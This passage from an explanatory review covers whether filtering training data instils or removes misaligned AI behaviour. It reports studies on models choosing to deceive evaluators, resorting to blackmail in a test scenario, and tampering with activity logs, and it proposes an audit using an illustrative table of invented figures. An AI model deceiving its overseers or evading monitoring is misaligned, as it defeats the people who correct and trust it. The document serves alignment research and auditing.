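Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. The blocklist also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the drop doesn't show that the hostile stories caused the misaligned choices. The stories of misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices only on the questions they matched, which suggests that the model learned what AIs do in those situations and not a general tendency to misbehave.

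Adding stories of well-behaved AI worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. A model trained on web text about treacherous AI can evidently still choose well on this test.

### What lasted through post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model whose training included stories of well-behaved AI.

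The stories also worked when they were introduced late. A model given them only in the last 1% of its training before post-training ended at 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the one given them throughout. An auditor investigating a model's values should therefore look closely at the final stages, where half a billion tokens can have as much effect as five billion spread over the whole run.

Oddly, the model that had read extra stories of misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the same kind of document only late in training, misalignment stayed higher after post-training, so exposure doesn't always help. Each model comes from a single training run, and the published error bars cover differences between question formats,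 so they don't measure how much a second run would have differed.

Two-option questions have limits too. A model that couldn't tell the options apart would score about 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, and could reflect confusion as much as misalignment. The wording of the options may also give the answer away. In the question about the successor, the aligned option includes the phrase "genuinely aligned", and the misaligned one mentions deceiving evaluators. A model could learn to choose options with phrases like "genuinely aligned" without becoming more likely to act in an aligned way. The held-out questions don't rule this out, since Claude wrote those as well.

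The researchers acknowledge that single questions are a simplistic test, but say their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. They also report that the added stories lowered average scores on general tests by 2–4 points and did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples in one narrow area starts to misbehave in others.

### The hypothesis about knowledge and propensities

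In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering kept biological knowledge out of a model much more durably than suppression did. Studies of toxic text had found something different, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. They reason that a developer can remove precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, by removing the small number of documents it comes from. But a propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from almost anything. They also suspect that a model may even need some experience of bad behaviour to avoid it.

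The clearest evidence for that last idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Their starting point is that a model represents a concept roughly as a direction among its internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i

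where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose a model has to fit three concepts into two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, their lines are 60° apart and each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If it has read little toxic text, it might place toxicity only 20° from medicine, for an entanglement of 0.94. Anyone who then pushed the model away from toxicity would push it away from medicine too. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it.

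They then trained language models with about a billion weights on C4, the corpus whose blocklist deleted many harmless pages, and added posts from the abusive forum 4chan. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25% and kept the amount of C4 text the same. Models trained on more 4chan produced more toxic text. The researchers also steered the models during text generation by shifting 30 internal components away from toxicity. With steering, models trained on moderate amounts of 4chan produced less toxic text than models trained on none, but larger amounts made the text more toxic again.

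Other measurements fit the explanation, though the differences are small. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal signals were about one percentage point better, on average, at recognising toxic text when the model had been trained on the most 4chan data. The models were small, the study covers only toxicity, and steering requires access to the model's internals. Still, judging a toxicity filter by testing the base model can mislead a developer, because the models' ranking can reverse after post-training or steering.

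In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the harmful material but changed its form. They had a language model rewrite unsafe web pages to add context. For example, an image-gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They also turned the worst pages into dialogues where an assistant refuses a harmful request, and marked unsafe passages with a special tag. The share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop reflects all the methods combined, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

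O'Brien and colleagues point out that in both toxicity studies, filtering sometimes made a safety-trained model easier to mislead with certain prompts. When they tested models from Maini and colleagues, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful further training better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a series of bad examples could still mislead them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering did shift a propensity, though only partly and much less than the added stories did. This complicates the hypothesis. A more cautious version is that filtering can weaken a propensity but is a poor way to remove one.

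### Teaching a model to refuse what it never read

If models need to understand bad material to reject it, it should be hard to train a model with a gap to refuse questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tested this with their models that had little medical knowledge. They trained each one to refuse consumers' health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested it on new examples of both.

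The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

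Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the token-filtered model because it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different, since most toxic sentences consist of words the model has seen in harmless settings. In a further test that supports their explanation, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore have trouble getting the model to refuse questions on one missing subject and attempt those on another.

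This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction, since medicine is knowledge. But it also means the refusals may depend on the gap. If unfamiliar words trigger them, they could weaken once the model has read some medicine. An auditor should repeat the refusal test after the relearning test to see whether the model still refuses.

### Traits that survive deletion

Removing examples of a trait from post-training often fails as well. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in June 2026, examines this problem in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training where a model imitates example answers. The team studied habits of Gemini models, including doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

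The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's post-training data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on different sets of answers to them. The model picked up both habits when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which other models had written. Because the prompts were the same, the habits must have come from the answers.

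The team then looked for the answers that caused these behaviours. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date stopped the confusion about the year, and doing the same on the 540 prompts that involved role-play stopped the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini answers may contain milder forms of the habits, or may together suggest a character who would have them, but the team can't yet say which. In either case, the model has only the remaining answers to generalise from when prompts are deleted, while replacing the answers trains it to do something else.

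In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found the same problem with seven habits of Olmo 3. They used several methods, including influence functions and a language model as judge, to rank 25,000 post-training examples by how much each seemed to encourage a habit. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, or something close to it, but the model retrained without the top 10% said so just as often.

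Most of the habits also appeared in a model trained only on coding problems. The most likely explanation is that midtraining, which included assistant-style conversations, had already exposed the model to them, and that almost any post-training elicits them. Refusal, however, did not appear after training on coding alone, and deleting the right examples reduced it.

Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other topics too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. The language model judge flagged 5,837 of the risky examples, and deleting everything it flagged lowered the rate to zero. Deleting a random half of the mixture lowered it only to 13.9%.

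These results suggest that whether a filter can remove a trait depends more on where the trait comes from than on whether it is knowledge or a propensity. Refusal is a propensity, but it came from an identifiable set of examples, so a filter could remove it. A fact repeated on thousands of ordinary pages would be hard to filter out, even though it is knowledge. Before accepting that a filter removed a trait, an auditor should check how widely the trait appears in the data from every training stage.

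### Changing a preference with random numbers

Excluding text can also have effects that nobody would guess from reading it. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, achieved something similar with numbers from an ordinary random number generator instead of a model.

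They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small assistant model, to continue nearly 20,000 lists with random numbers from 0 to 999. Using a simplified form of the influence calculation described earlier, they estimated how much each number in the replies pushed the model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. Then they retrained the original model, masking the loss on the numbers that pushed against the chosen animal.

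For elephants, masking a selected 27% of the numbers raised the share of answers naming the animal from 17% to 80%. Masking the 27% that most favoured elephants instead reduced it to almost zero, and masking numbers at random changed little. Every list was still in the training text, and a person reading the masked numbers would have found nothing about elephants.

Ordinary filters are unlikely to do this by accident, since they don't select text for its influence on a preference, and random masking had no such effect. The influential numbers also differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why it works. Auditors should record how the developer chose what to mask, because a sample of the masked text may look harmless.

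### Is good behaviour that rests on a gap alignment?

Suppose a filtered model behaves well in every test. Some people would still deny that it is aligned, on the following grounds:

1. An aligned model behaves well even when it could get away with behaving badly.
2. This model behaves well because its training left out certain material.
3. If it met that material, it would behave worse.
4. It is therefore not aligned, however well it behaves now.

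The first premise is a view about what alignment means. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) similarly holds that developers need control over an AI's motivations that prevents it from going rogue "even in contexts where successful rogue behavior is a genuine option". Good behaviour under safe conditions is only the first step in his plan.

One reply is that reliable good behaviour is what matters, whatever produced it. We don't call an honest person a fraud because a worse upbringing would have made them dishonest. Every model's values depend on what its corpus included and left out, so if that dependence ruled out alignment, no model could be aligned. If a model never encounters the missing material, its users are as safe as they would be with a model that had read it without its values changing.

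The counterargument is that calling a model reliable should mean it is reliable in the conditions in which people will use it. A model can acquire the missing material through further training, a search tool, its own inferences or another model's text. Testers who never supplied that material have shown only that the model is reliable while the gap lasts. This objection is serious for a model with public weights or web access, but weaker for one that sorts invoices on a closed system.

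The third premise does not follow from the second. A gap may have helped to form a model's habits without being needed to maintain them, in which case the model could keep those habits after seeing the missing text. Or the gap may be the only thing preventing bad behaviour, as when a model doesn't tamper with its activity log because it doesn't know that the log exists. The main results of *Alignment Pretraining* don't show which is true of its filtered model, because they don't include a version that was later shown the missing text. They do show that such text need not make a model behave badly, since the best-behaved model had been shown it.

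A model's behaviour also doesn't always show why it made a choice. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, argues that researchers should distinguish more clearly between a model's actions and its motivations, and be humble about predicting the effects of training meant to change motivations. Two models can both tell an overseer the truth, one because it puts honesty first and the other because it has never come across the idea of deceiving an overseer.

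*Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (Cam, 2026) presents a harder case. It proposes filtering out details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods to help testers catch bad behaviour. This gap could make test results more trustworthy, but only until the model learns those details some other way.

### The before-and-after test

An auditor can test whether the third premise holds for a particular model by supplying the missing material and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

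1. Write scenarios in which a model could act well or badly, and let it reply freely instead of choosing between two options. Include some long tasks with tools if the model can handle them.
2. Measure how often the model acts badly. Record refusals and confused replies separately, since a non-answer has several possible causes.
3. Put the missing material in the prompt and repeat the scenarios. In separate conversations, use a control text of the same length and style on another subject.
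4. Train one copy of the model on the missing material and another on the control text, with the same settings and number of tokens, and measure both again.
5. Do all of this with a comparison model that had the material in its original corpus.

The control text is essential because any further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and any long prompt can distract it. The people or software judging the replies should not be told which text the model received.

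Suppose the developer removed all writing about AI systems that deceive their overseers. The auditor tests the models on 1,000 scenarios, and the table shows the share in which each model deceives someone. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Filtered model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12% | 14% |
| Control text in the prompt | 13% | 14% |
| Missing material in the prompt | 19% | 15% |
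| After training on the control text | 15% | 15% |
| After training on the missing material | 31% | 16% |

The effect of the material is the rate with it minus the rate with the control text. For further training of the filtered model, that is 31 − 15 = 16 points, with a 95% interval of

0.16 ± 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000) = 0.16 ± 0.036

or about 12 to 20 points. The effect in the prompt is 6 points, give or take about 3. For the comparison model, both effects are 1 point, which could easily be chance. These intervals cover only the choice of scenarios, so the auditor should also repeat the training with several random seeds.

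The filtered model looked slightly better at the start, but much of its good behaviour depended on the gap in its training data. The comparison model was trained on text about deceptive AI and stayed mostly honest, so the developer would probably do better to restore the filtered material and add examples of AI systems that behave well.

If the control text had also raised the filtered model's rate to 31%, the problem would be further training in general. If the comparison model had reached 31% too, the material would be harmful even to a model already trained on it, perhaps because text near the end of training has more influence. If the filtered model had stayed at about 15%, that amount of the material would not have changed its good behaviour, though a larger amount still might.

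The amount of training data matters a good deal. According to *consider keeping your threat models private*, Hu and colleagues needed "mountains of data" for their largest effects when they trained models on documents about AI misbehaviour. The auditor should therefore test several amounts, including one close to what the model would receive in ordinary use, and report the smallest that changes its behaviour.

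The form of the material also matters, because stories in which an AI deceives people both give the model information about deception and set an example it can copy. To separate these effects, the auditor can write a neutral version that gives the same facts, such as what the activity log records and who reads it, without describing any misconduct. If the neutral version has the same effect as the stories, the model was behaving well only because it lacked the facts. If only the stories have an effect, the model is probably imitating them, and the auditor can check this by giving it matching stories in which the AI has the same opportunity and behaves well.

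*Alignment Pretraining* released its models and both sets of machine-written documents, so an auditor could practise on them. The filtered model has the gap, and the unfiltered one can serve as the comparison. The documents already include versions of the same situations that show good behaviour and misbehaviour. The auditor would have to add a control text on another subject and replace the two-option questions with open ones.
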